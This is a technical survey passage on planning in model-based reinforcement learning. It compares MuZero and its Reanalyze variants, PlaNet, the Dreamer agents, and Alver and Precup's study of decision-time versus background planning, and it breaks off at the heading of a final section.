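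Search usually works better with a network that has trained for longer, so MuZero Reanalyze, a variant, searches positions from stored games again with the latest weights. The agent has already moved in those positions, so the new search only provides a better training target. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these fresh policy targets for 80% of the variant's updates. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what the main version used, the variant reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent they listed with that much data.

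In the three-state example, suppose the model has learned that the reward in B has dropped from 10 to 1, but the policy still favours left at A. A new search from a stored visit to A can find that left is worth 3.6 and right 4.5. Training on that result trains the network to favour right before the agent returns to A. This is background planning, although each update uses a whole tree search where Dyna uses a single simulated step. The search control is as simple as in Dyna-Q, since the basic algorithm picks stored positions at random.

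Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) extended the idea, which they spelled "Reanalyse", in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*. They varied the share of training targets that come from stored positions. At 0%, the agent learns only from the searches it makes while playing. At 100%, it never acts during training and can learn entirely from another program's recorded games. They named this version MuZero Unplugged. Trained on recordings of DQN, an older model-free agent, playing 46 Atari games, it did at least as well as DQN in 44.

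They also separated the two uses of search. The table gives median normalised scores over the 46 games:

| How the policy learned | Acting from the policy | Acting by search |
|---|---|---|
| Copying every recorded action | 54 | 170 |
| Copying only the recorded actions that looked good | 156 | 173 |
| Learning from search results | 203 | 265 |

Search during training helped more than search during play, but each helped on its own. Search during play added 116 points to the weakest policy but only 17 to the policy that copied good actions, so how much it helps depends partly on how much the policy can still improve. A one-step lookahead gave much of the benefit. An agent that learned from search results and then chose the action with the best predicted value one step ahead scored 240.

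### Which label the researchers used

Schrittwieser and colleagues cited Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook in the first MuZero paper, but they wrote of "search" and "planning" without using the terms "background planning" or "decision-time planning". They called the training method they adopted from AlphaZero "search-based policy iteration". In 2021, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero plans both offline, when it learns from data, and online, when it interacts with an environment. Offline planning corresponds to background planning, and online planning to decision-time planning.

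Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues did apply the textbook's terms in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). They defined background and decision-time planning and described a family of hybrids in which a planner trains a policy that in turn guides the planner. They placed MuZero in this family and called it approximate policy iteration. They also described Reanalyze as "Dyna-like" training on data the agent has already seen.

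*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) uses "decision-time planning" for the tree search in AlphaZero and its relatives, but it also lists AlphaZero among the methods that use a model to improve learning, and notes that the two categories can overlap. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defines background planning as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision. Reanalyze fits this definition, even though it runs the same search that MuZero uses to choose a move.

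The label therefore depends on the job the search is doing:

| Search | Starting point | Use of the result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| During play after training | Current state | Choosing the action | Decision-time planning |
| During play in training | Current state | Choosing the action, then training the network | Decision-time planning with a lasting result |
| Reanalyze | A past state | Training the network | Background planning |

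### Does search help more in learning or in acting?

Hamrick and colleagues, also at DeepMind, removed MuZero's uses of search in different combinations and trained each version ten times on each of eight tasks. Two tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. Two more were Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The other four were 9×9 Go and three simulated control problems, in which the agent had to swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah-like figure run, and make a humanoid stand.

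They separated three uses of search: computing the training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test. Their most reduced version used only one-step lookahead to compute its targets and always acted from its policy. On a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is full MuZero, its median score was 46.7. The other versions all acted from the policy in the final test:

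| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Adding search in the final test raises the median by only about ten points, from 90.3 to 100. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search helps mainly during training, by providing better targets and leading the agent to more useful experience. A decision-time search that chooses training moves therefore contributes to learning even when its results never become targets, because it changes which positions the agent sees.

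Acrobot and Go were large exceptions to the median, reaching only 32.6 and 55.5 without search in the final test. Against a strong amateur-level program, the Go agent won 72% of its games when it used search and 40% when it didn't. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra search time helps far more in Go than in Atari. The experiment also adds test-time search last, after the policy has already learned from search. In the tests with recorded games, search during play helped much more when the policy was weak.

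The searches didn't need to be deep to be useful. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the agents did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. Deep trees made the results worse in Minipacman. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning.

They then tested whether search helps an agent cope with unfamiliar situations by having agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes play new ones. With the learned model, performance improved slightly with up to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply with more. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the model, the agents performed far worse than they would have after training directly on the new mazes.

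When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator as a perfect model. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. It therefore examined actions that the agent rarely takes. The value function was probably wrong about those actions, which led the search to overestimate some of them.

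### The model away from its own policy

He and colleagues asked whether MuZero's learned model has the same weakness. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Then they compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave for that sequence.

For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over short sequences, but the errors grew steadily with length, even within the number of steps used in training. The model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's errors tended to be larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

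This limits how much planning can improve the policy, because a better policy is likely to choose actions that the current one rarely takes. He and colleagues saved each agent at several stages of training and used the early models to evaluate the agent's later, better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because they could compare only five steps there.

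They then measured what the model contributes to planning without the value function, by replacing the value estimates at the edge of the search with random simulated play. They also removed the policy prior, so the search treated all actions alike. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this unguided search failed completely with the learned model. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search with the real environment as its model. With the prior restored, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although by much less than with a perfect model, and did not beat the policy in Breakout.

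The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search close to actions the agent has often taken, which the model predicts best. He et al. speculated that MuZero's success may come less from planning with the model than from the richer representation of policies and values that the network gains by learning the model.

Three fairly small tasks are too little evidence to answer that question for Go, where the learned model supported searches 100 times longer than those in training. The two findings are compatible, since MuZero's policy prior guided those long searches too.

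### Successors up to 2026

Most of MuZero's successors change one part and keep the loop of searching and then learning from the search. Murphy covers several of them in his overview of the field, and *MiniZero* (2023) lists two, Gumbel MuZero and EfficientZero, as more efficient learners:

| Successor | Change |
|---|---|
| Sampled MuZero | Searches over a sample of possible actions, for tasks with very many or continuous actions |
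| Stochastic MuZero | Models chance events, for games such as backgammon and 2048 |
| Gumbel MuZero | Improves the planning step, so that the program learns well from very small searches |
| EfficientZero | Trains the model to predict its own next hidden state |

According to He and colleagues, Gumbel MuZero reached strong performance in Go with only two or four simulations per move. EfficientZero addresses the quality of the model more directly by adding a loss, the squared difference between the hidden state the model predicts after an action and the one the network computes from the next real observation. He and colleagues warned that their conclusions about MuZero don't carry over directly to models with extra losses of this kind. Hamrick and colleagues had tried something similar by also training MuZero's model to reconstruct observations. This made the model slightly more accurate,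 but planning played much the same role.

Tree search may not be necessary for learning from recorded games. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) describes an agent that simulates only one step with its model and trains its policy on the estimated advantage of each action. The agent outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% on the Atari recordings. On the same hardware, it took 1 hour to reach a score that MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours to reach.

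The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces MuZero's influence through work on learning from little data, offline learning, chance events and complex actions, with examples up to 2024. It covers Dyna-style updates and methods that replan at every step in one chapter and search with a learned model in another, so its chapters don't follow Sutton and Barto's division.

Zhao's thesis is about the danger of trusting a model where it is wrong. He studied agents that generate target states while planning, and found that most of them accept even targets that are impossible to reach. He added a learned evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects the ones it can't. He tested the evaluator in both decision-time and background planning, and it significantly improved several kinds of agent.

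## PlaNet and Dreamer, one kind of model used in two ways

MuZero searches with its model both to choose moves and to train its network. PlaNet (2018) and Dreamer (2019) each use a learned model for only one of these purposes. PlaNet searches before every action and keeps nothing from the search, while Dreamer trains a policy on simulated experience and then uses that policy to act. Danijar Hafner is the first author of both papers, and the agents learn the same kind of model, so comparing them comes close to testing when to plan, although several other things changed between them.

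Both agents control simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The agents see only 64 × 64 pixel camera images, and each action consists of one or more continuous numbers. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 1,000.

### A model that remembers and guesses

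Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced both PlaNet and its model, the recurrent state-space model. The model's state has two parts:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

sₜ ~ p(sₜ | hₜ)

The first part, h, is a memory that a neural network updates from the previous state and action. The second part, s, is a random draw from a distribution that depends on h. Two more networks predict the reward and the image from h and s.

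Hafner and colleagues also tried each part alone. The agent didn't learn at all without the random part, and it did worse without the memory. A model with only the memory can predict just one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A model with only the random part has trouble keeping information over many steps, which matters when the cart rolls out of the camera's view.

To train the model, an encoder network looks at each real image and infers s from it. Training then adjusts all the networks to increase

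Σₜ [ ln p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + ln p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − KL( q(sₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ) ) ]

The first two terms are high when the model reconstructs the image oₜ and the reward rₜ accurately. The last term measures the gap between q, the state the encoder infers after seeing the image, and p, the state the model predicted beforehand. Shrinking this gap trains the model to predict states without images. The agent can then simulate thousands of action sequences at once because it doesn't have to generate the images.

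### PlaNet searches before every action

PlaNet chooses actions by the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidates and moves towards the best ones:

1. For each of the next 12 actions, the planner starts with a bell curve centred on 0.
2. It draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these curves.
3. It runs each sequence through the model and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It refits the curves to the 100 best sequences.
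5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it takes the mean of the curve for the first action.

Suppose each action is a single number, and the first actions in the 100 best sequences average 0.4 and hardly vary. The first actions in the next 1,000 sequences will then be close to 0.4.

This takes about 120,000 predictions per decision. After acting, PlaNet resets the curves, because old curves could trap the search near a mediocre plan. It has no policy network or value function, so it keeps only the model between decisions, which makes it an unusually pure decision-time planner.

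PlaNet also repeats each chosen action for 2 to 8 time steps, depending on the task, so 12 planned actions cover 24 to 96 time steps.

After 1,000 episodes, PlaNet performed about as well on most of six tasks as D4PG, a strong model-free agent, did after 100,000. To see how much using a learned model hurt performance, Hafner and colleagues ran the same search with the real simulator. Searching with the simulator scored higher than PlaNet at reaching for a target (964 against 832), but no higher at making a cheetah-like figure run (656 against 662).

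For the cheetah, then, the search itself seems to have limited the score. Planning with the real simulator under other search settings gave scores from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 actions was too short and about 8 was best, while much longer horizons did worse because there were more sequences to search. Since searching further ahead wasn't a reliable way to account for distant rewards, a value function was an obvious alternative, and Hafner and colleagues suggested one for future work.

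### Dreamer practises first

A year later, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, added the value function and also replaced the search with a policy. Dreamer has two networks besides its world model. The actor outputs an action for each model state, and the critic estimates the state's value. The agent learns in a loop:

1. It draws 50 stored sequences of 50 steps and trains the world model on them.
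2. From each of these 2,500 steps, it imagines a trajectory of 15 steps, in which the actor chooses the actions and the model predicts the states and rewards.
3. It estimates the return from each imagined state and uses the estimates to train the actor and the critic.
4. After 100 rounds, it plays one real episode, choosing actions with the actor plus some random noise, and stores the result.

The return estimate combines the imagined rewards with the critic's values:

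Vₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁ ]

Here v is the critic's value, and V equals v at the last imagined state. With λ = 0, the estimate uses the critic after a single step, while with λ = 1 it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only at the end. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95.

In the three-state example, a reward in B has dropped from 10 to 1, but the critic still gives B a value of 10. An imagined trajectory starts at A, goes left to B and takes the action whose reward dropped, which ends the episode. The estimate at B is 1. With γ = 0.9, the estimate at A is 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.305. A one-step update at A would give 9 until the planner had corrected B. The actor still has to learn that the other action in B gives a reward of 4 and that going right is even better.

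The critic learns to match these estimates. Each step of an imagined trajectory is the output of a neural network, so Dreamer can use calculus to compute how a small change in an action would affect the return through all the later imagined states. It then adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the return. PlaNet's search uses no such gradients and only compares the total predicted rewards of complete action sequences.

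When Dreamer acts, it uses its world model to compute its current model state from the images and actions so far, and the actor outputs an action from that state. A Dyna-Q agent, by contrast, can act from its table alone. Dreamer uses the model at this stage only to compute the state, not to predict what any action would lead to.

With each action repeated twice, an episode has 500 decisions. Dreamer imagines 3.75 million steps between episodes, or 7,500 per decision, compared with PlaNet's 120,000. Dreamer took about 3 hours to train per million time steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet. After training, Dreamer can choose actions without imagining any steps, while PlaNet still has to search at every decision.

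### The published scores

Hafner and colleagues compared the two agents on 20 tasks after 5 million time steps, or 5,000 episodes. Dreamer averaged 823 and PlaNet 333. D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million steps, on the 18 tasks for which it had scores. The table shows the range of the results:

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 945 | 962 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 495 | 499 |
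| Four-legged robot, running | 280 | 888 |
| Cart and pole, swinging up with sparse rewards | 1 | 812 |
| Hopper, hopping | 0 | 369 |
| Acrobot, swinging up | 3 | 365 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 333 | 823 |

Dreamer scored higher than PlaNet on all 20 tasks, but the difference was tiny on some, and on others PlaNet scored almost nothing. The difference in when each one plans is unlikely to explain such an uneven gap on its own.

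### What else was different

The first difference is in PlaNet's settings. To treat all the tasks alike, Hafner and colleagues ran PlaNet again with two repeats per action everywhere, and noted that its scores therefore differ from those in the 2018 paper. On the six tasks that both papers cover, the change is large:

| Task | Repeats in 2018 | PlaNet, 2018 (1 million steps) | PlaNet, rerun (5 million steps) | Dreamer (5 million steps) |
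|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, swinging up | 8 | 821 | 313 | 834 |
| Reacher, easy version | 4 | 832 | 469 | 935 |
| Cheetah, running | 4 | 662 | 496 | 895 |
| Finger, spinning | 2 | 700 | 495 | 499 |
| Cup, catching a ball | 4 | 930 | 456 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 2 | 951 | 945 | 962 |
| Average | | 816 | 529 | 848 |

The PlaNet rerun trails Dreamer by 319 points on average, but the original PlaNet, with a fifth as much experience, trails it by only 32. The 2018 paper lists the number of times each action is repeated among the settings that mattered most. If the rerun kept the 12-action horizon, its planner looked 24 time steps ahead in the cart-and-pole task instead of 96. The common setting of two repeats also suited Dreamer, which did best with that number in a small test.

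The original scores aren't a fair comparison either, because PlaNet's repeats were tuned for each of those six tasks and Dreamer's were not. The repeats don't explain everything, since PlaNet's score for spinning the finger fell from 700 to 495 with the same number of repeats. PlaNet's scores seem sensitive to the setup in general. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a later study that changed the planning and training horizons, also got results that differ from the published ones.

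The second difference is that Dreamer learns a value function. PlaNet counts only the rewards within its horizon, so if no candidate sequence reaches a reward in that time, they all get the same predicted return. This probably explains PlaNet's score of 1 on the sparse cart-and-pole task. Dreamer's critic can pass the value of a distant reward back to earlier states, as relaxation planning does in Dyna.

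Hafner and colleagues tested this with a version of Dreamer that has an actor but no critic. It plans in the background, like Dreamer, but like PlaNet it maximizes only the rewards within the imagined trajectory. This version and PlaNet both did well on tasks that mostly need quick reactions, such as walking, and badly on those that need foresight, such as acrobot and hopper. With a horizon of 20 steps, full Dreamer beat both on 16 tasks and tied on the other 4. It was also much less sensitive to the length of the horizon.

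The three agents fill three of the four possible combinations:

| | No value function | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Search before each action | PlaNet | Not tested |
| Trained policy | Dreamer without its critic | Dreamer |

The right-hand column, where agents have a value function, would show the effect of timing most clearly, but one of its cells is empty. In the left-hand column, neither agent has a value function, and both were shortsighted regardless of when they planned. A value function at the end of PlaNet's search might have closed much of its gap with Dreamer. MuZero's search uses a value function this way, though with a different model and on different tasks.

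PlaNet and Dreamer use the same kind of model, but each agent trains its model on data it gathers itself. If an agent never gets the hopper to hop, it trains its model without any examples of hopping. Some of the performance gap between the two may therefore come from one agent gathering better data and so learning a better model.

The comparison shows that a policy trained in imagination can replace a fairly computationally heavy search without losing performance on these tasks. It doesn't show how much of the 490-point difference comes from background planning.

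### How close Dreamer is to Dyna

Hafner and colleagues cited Sutton's 1991 Dyna paper for the three parts of Dreamer: learning a model, learning behaviour and acting in the environment. The loop is the same as Dyna's in outline. Like Dyna-Q, Dreamer draws its starting states at random from past experience, with no queue to pick out the most useful ones.

In other respects Dreamer is closer to Dyna-AHC, which also keeps a policy separate from its values and uses that policy to choose the simulated actions. But Sutton's agents simulated single steps and applied the same update to real and simulated experience. Dreamer simulates 15 steps at a time, and its actor and critic learn only from these simulated steps. It uses real experience to train the world model and to provide starting points for the simulations.

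That makes Dreamer depend on its model more than Dyna does. A Dyna agent with a bad model still learns something from each real step. Dreamer's behaviour can improve only as far as its model is right, though it keeps collecting real episodes that can correct the model.

### DreamerV2 and DreamerV3

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) adapted Dreamer to 55 Atari games. The new version, DreamerV2, replaced the bell curves in the random part of the state with categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed list of values. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on this benchmark by learning behaviour inside a separately trained world model. It also outscored the best model-free agents that run on a single graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues estimated that training one MuZero agent on such a processor would take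 more than two months.

They also revised the actor's update. Following the gradient through the model worked much better for continuous control, but Reinforce worked much better in Atari. Reinforce raises the probability of an action if its return was higher than the critic expected and lowers it if it was lower, much as Dyna-AHC does.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses Reinforce for every task. Its critic also learns from stored real trajectories, which are given a weight of 0.3, while imagined ones are given a weight of 1. Both changes bring Dreamer closer to Dyna.

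Hafner and colleagues designed DreamerV3 mainly to work without tuning. They used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight groups, helped by techniques that keep rewards and returns of very different sizes on a similar scale. The agent beat the best specialised agents in one of these groups, 20 control tasks with image input like those of 2019, with only 1 million time steps. It also outscored MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computing power.

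Search kept an advantage on a set of 26 Atari games with only about two hours of play each, where EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, had the best published result. Hafner and colleagues pointed out that EfficientZero also resets levels early to get more varied data, which makes it hard to compare with Dreamer.

Dreamer's model also differs from MuZero's in learning to reconstruct the screen. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction error from shaping DreamerV3's internal states, performance fell far more than when they stopped the reward and value errors from doing so. In the 2019 experiments, a Dreamer whose model learned only to predict rewards also did poorly.

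DreamerV3's best-known result is in the video game Minecraft, where it learned from scratch to collect diamonds. Getting one requires obtaining 12 items in sequence. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million time steps. Each trained for nine days on one graphics processor, without human examples. Like earlier researchers, they made blocks easier to break. Scientific American (2025) reported Hafner's estimate that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes.

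*Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). The abstract makes the same claims, but adds "to our knowledge" to the one that Dreamer was the first to collect diamonds this way.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the recurrent model with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Dreamer 4 never plays Minecraft during training. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in three phases:

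1. The model learns to predict the video.
2. The agent learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks.
3. The agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined trajectories, while the transformer stays fixed.

They then tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, in which it controlled a mouse and keyboard and followed a fixed list of intermediate tasks. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of the games and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built from Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

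DreamerV3 practised in the game itself and had an easier way of breaking blocks, so the 0.7% doesn't mean that Dreamer 4 is worse. The more useful comparison is with the policy from the second phase, before any imagined practice. The third phase raised the success rates and made the agent faster, and it helped most with the hardest items.

Earlier Dreamers alternate between acting and imagining, as Dyna does. Dreamer 4 finishes its planning before its first real move, like dynamic programming, so it can't use its own play to find and correct errors in its model. To limit the effect of these errors, its training penalizes the policy for straying far from the one it learned by imitation. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect when it keeps the search near familiar actions.

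### "Latent imagination" and "planning"

The PlaNet paper describes its method as "online planning", and the first Dreamer paper describes learning by "latent imagination", where "latent" refers to the model's internal states. Neither uses the terms "background planning" or "decision-time planning", even though the Dreamer paper cites Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook. Hafner and colleagues did draw the distinction in 2019, when they wrote that an agent can maximize imagined rewards either with a policy, for which they cited Sutton's Dyna paper, or by online planning.

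Later papers use "planning" less consistently. The DreamerV2 paper cites Sutton for the idea that predicting outcomes makes planning possible, and calls the length of an imagined trajectory the "planning horizon". The DreamerV3 paper says that the world model "enables planning", but that the agent chooses its real actions "without lookahead planning". In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap listed planning and reinforcement learning in imagination as alternatives.

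PlaNet and Dreamer both plan in Sutton and Barto's sense. Dreamer also fits Zhao's definition of background planning, since its imagined trajectories don't immediately improve its next action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the older phrase "latent imagination" to describe how DreamerV3 learns.

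## A direct comparison of the two kinds of planning

Dreamer has a value function and PlaNet doesn't, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of when each one plans. Safa Alver and Doina Precup, of Mila and McGill University in Montreal, avoided this problem in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by giving both kinds of planner a value function. They worked out in theory which kind should do better, then tested their predictions in small grid worlds. In August 2024 they published a revised version under a new title, with one of their main conclusions changed.

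### Planning as dynamic programming

Dynamic programming has two standard methods that, given enough time, find the best policy for a known model. Policy iteration, which Dyna-AHC approximates, alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Value iteration applies the Bellman optimality equation as an update to one state after another until the values stop changing, without fully evaluating any policy.

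Alver and Precup treat decision-time planning as policy iteration focused on the current state, and background planning as value iteration on whichever states the planner samples. Algorithms of each kind differ in how much of the procedure they carry out:

| Planner | What it amounts to | For which states |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a base policy | One round of policy iteration | The current one |
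| Limited search, then stored values | More than one round | The current one |
| Exhaustive search | Policy iteration to the end | The current one |
| Dyna-Q with a few updates per step | Part of value iteration | Those it samples |
| Dyna-Q run until its values settle | Value iteration to the end | All, if it samples each at least once |

On this account, an exhaustive search and a completed Dyna-Q would choose equally good actions if they had the same model. Any difference in their results must come from how far each one carries its planning or from differences between their models.

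In the three-state example with its original rewards, rollouts from a base policy that always takes the reward of 4 in state B send the agent right, while value iteration run to convergence sends it left, to the reward of 10.

### When more planning does harm

The 2022 paper's simplest comparison is between these two extremes. The decision-time planner learns a model from experience and uses it for Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts. The background planner is a version of Dyna-Q that, after every episode, plans until its values converge. Both store their values and models in tables.

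Judged by the model, Dyna-Q's policy is always at least as good, because it carries the improvement further. Judged by the real environment, it can be worse. Suppose the model still predicts a reward of 10 in B, but the real reward has dropped to 1:

| | Return the model predicts | Real return if the model is right | Real return if the 10 is now 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (right) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
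| Full planning (left, then the 10) | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |

The rollout planner does better with the outdated model only because it didn't plan far enough to find the reward that no longer exists.

Alver and Precup call a model performance-resembling if it ranks the two planners' policies in the same order as the environment does, and performance-contrasting if it ranks them in the opposite order. They proved that, when both planners use the same model, background planning does at least as well if the model is performance-resembling, and decision-time planning does at least as well if it is performance-contrasting. The proof takes only a few lines. Background planning does at least as well inside the model, and the definition then determines which planner does at least as well in the environment. The result is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show how often a learned model gets the order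 right.

Comparing agents that learn their models requires stronger assumptions, because each planner gathers its own experience and ends up with its own model. If the best policy in the background planner's model is the worst possible one in reality, decision-time planning does as well or better. If it is also the best one in reality, background planning does as well or better. A tabular model becomes exact in the limit if the agent explores enough, so Alver and Precup expected background planning to do as well or better eventually. They noted that neither result is guaranteed once the agent approximates its values instead of storing them in a table.

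They tested these predictions on a grid where the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and is penalized on the way in proportion to its distance from the goal. Each move goes wrong with probability 0.1. They first gave both planners ten hand-made models that put the goal in different places, ranging from as misleading as possible to correct. Decision-time planning did better with the five misleading models, and background planning did better with the other five.

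They then let both agents begin with a misleading model and correct it through experience. Decision-time planning led at first, but background planning overtook it. The same thing happened after they changed the rewards at 25 episodes. The agents already knew how their moves worked and had to learn only the rewards. The pattern was similar when the agents had to share one value among several neighbouring squares.

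### What changed between 2022 and 2024

In the 2022 abstract, Alver and Precup wrote that decision-time planning does not perform as well as background planning in its classical form. The European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning accepted a revised version, *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, in 2024. That version reports that the two perform on par in their simplest forms. Alver and Precup didn't explain why they changed the claim.

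The most likely reason is that Alver and Precup changed the decision-time planner. In the 2022 version, it made only one round of improvement on a fixed, randomly chosen base policy, however long the agent ran, while Dyna-Q reached the best policy for its model. This choice of planners largely determined the result. In the revised version, the rollouts use a policy that keeps improving, and they prove that the two planners perform equally well once both models are value-equivalent, as MuZero's model is meant to be.

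In the three-state example, the rollout planner finds the 10 when it plans in B and changes its base policy to choose the 10 instead of the 4. The next time it runs rollouts from A, left is worth 9, so the agent goes left, as Dyna-Q does. But this happens only if the agent visits B. Its first rollouts from A favour right, so without some exploration it would never plan in B or find the 10. Even if both methods reach the same result, they may learn at different speeds.

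### The same test with neural networks

Both versions report that decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better in modern agents, which use neural networks for their values and models.

Alver and Precup took both agents in their 2022 experiments from a 2021 paper by Zhao, Precup and others. The decision-time agent searches with its model before each move, exploring the most promising action sequences first, and uses its value network to evaluate the states where the search stops. It trains that network only on real transitions. The background agent picks the action with the highest stored value and trains its network on batches of real transitions, simulated transitions or both. The published code for the background agent performed very poorly, so Alver and Precup wrote their own version.

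They ran each agent 50 times in four small MiniGrid worlds, where the agent has to reach a green square, in some cases without stepping on lava. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The decision-time agent looked 1, 5 or 15 steps ahead and did slightly worse with longer searches, because the model's errors build up from step to step. The background agent simulated only single steps, but simulated experience still slowed its learning, and when it learned from simulated experience alone, it sometimes never reached the best performance. Simulated experience hurt it most in the two worlds that were harder to model.

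Suppose the real reward in B is 1, but a neural network keeps predicting 10. The background agent takes the action and corrects its stored value to 1, but a simulated update raises the value to 10 again. Another simulated update passes the error back to A, so the agent keeps going left. The decision-time agent never trains on the prediction. If it searches one step from A, it uses the stored value of 4 for B and goes right. If it searches two steps, it reaches the false 10 and goes left, so a short search limits the effect of the network's error.

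Alver and Precup tested transfer in the RDS environment, which generates a new lava pattern for every episode. The agents trained at a lava density of 0.35 and then faced rotated versions of the task at densities from 0.25 to 0.45. When the agents could keep learning after the switch, the background agent adapted more slowly than the decision-time agent. When they had to perform immediately, the decision-time agent did significantly better at every density. The paper reports returns only as curves, so the exact size of this advantage is hard to determine.

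The neural agents in the 2024 version are deep MPC (model predictive control) and deep Dyna-Q. They have the same network designs, learning rate and discount factor. Deep MPC searches five steps before acting, and deep Dyna-Q adds 128 simulated transitions to each batch of 128 real ones.

### What else could explain the result

Alver and Precup gave three reasons for the success of modern decision-time planners: better search, values trained only on real experience, and the ability to improve on the learned policy during the test. Only the last comes from planning at decision time itself. A background planner could also avoid learning values from bad simulations, for example by waiting to plan until its model is good enough.

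Many modern background planners train the model for a while before using it. Alver and Precup gave DreamerV2 as an example, and wrote that a long enough delay could even prevent the harm from simulated data. They left out the delay because they thought it would be unfair to the decision-time agent. That is a reasonable way to equalise experience, but it denies background planners a standard protection against that harm. Dreamer outscored PlaNet even though its actor and critic learn only from simulated steps, so the failures in MiniGrid aren't a general property of learning from simulation. Zhao's evaluator also helped background planners by rejecting updates that would have destabilised their values.

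The decision-time agent doesn't plan only at decision time either. Alver and Precup count a store of past transitions as a type of model, so by their own account the agent learns its value network by planning with that store. They also classify any algorithm that plans online, including MuZero, as decision-time planning. Their result is therefore better read as comparing agents that look ahead using learned values with agents that act on learned values directly.

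Those values may also explain why the decision-time agent coped with rewards that come only at the goal. Hamrick and colleagues warned that decision-time planning, although it often adapts quickly to new situations, may be insufficient for tasks with sparse rewards. PlaNet, which has no value function, struggled on such tasks.

Computation is another confound. A comparison by return or by number of real steps leaves out the computation the decision-time agent uses to search before every move. The 2022 paper concerns tasks that need fast responses, but according to its checklist, it does not report the total computation used.

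The comparison also depends on how the tasks change. The immediate-transfer test scores the background agent before it can plan for the new task, while the decision-time agent can use its model on the new layout straight away, as long as the model's predictions still hold there. The gap might be smaller if the agents had some idle time between the switch and the test. Decision-time planning may also help little in a new layout, as in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar mazes, where MuZero's search helped only slightly.

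### Agents that do both

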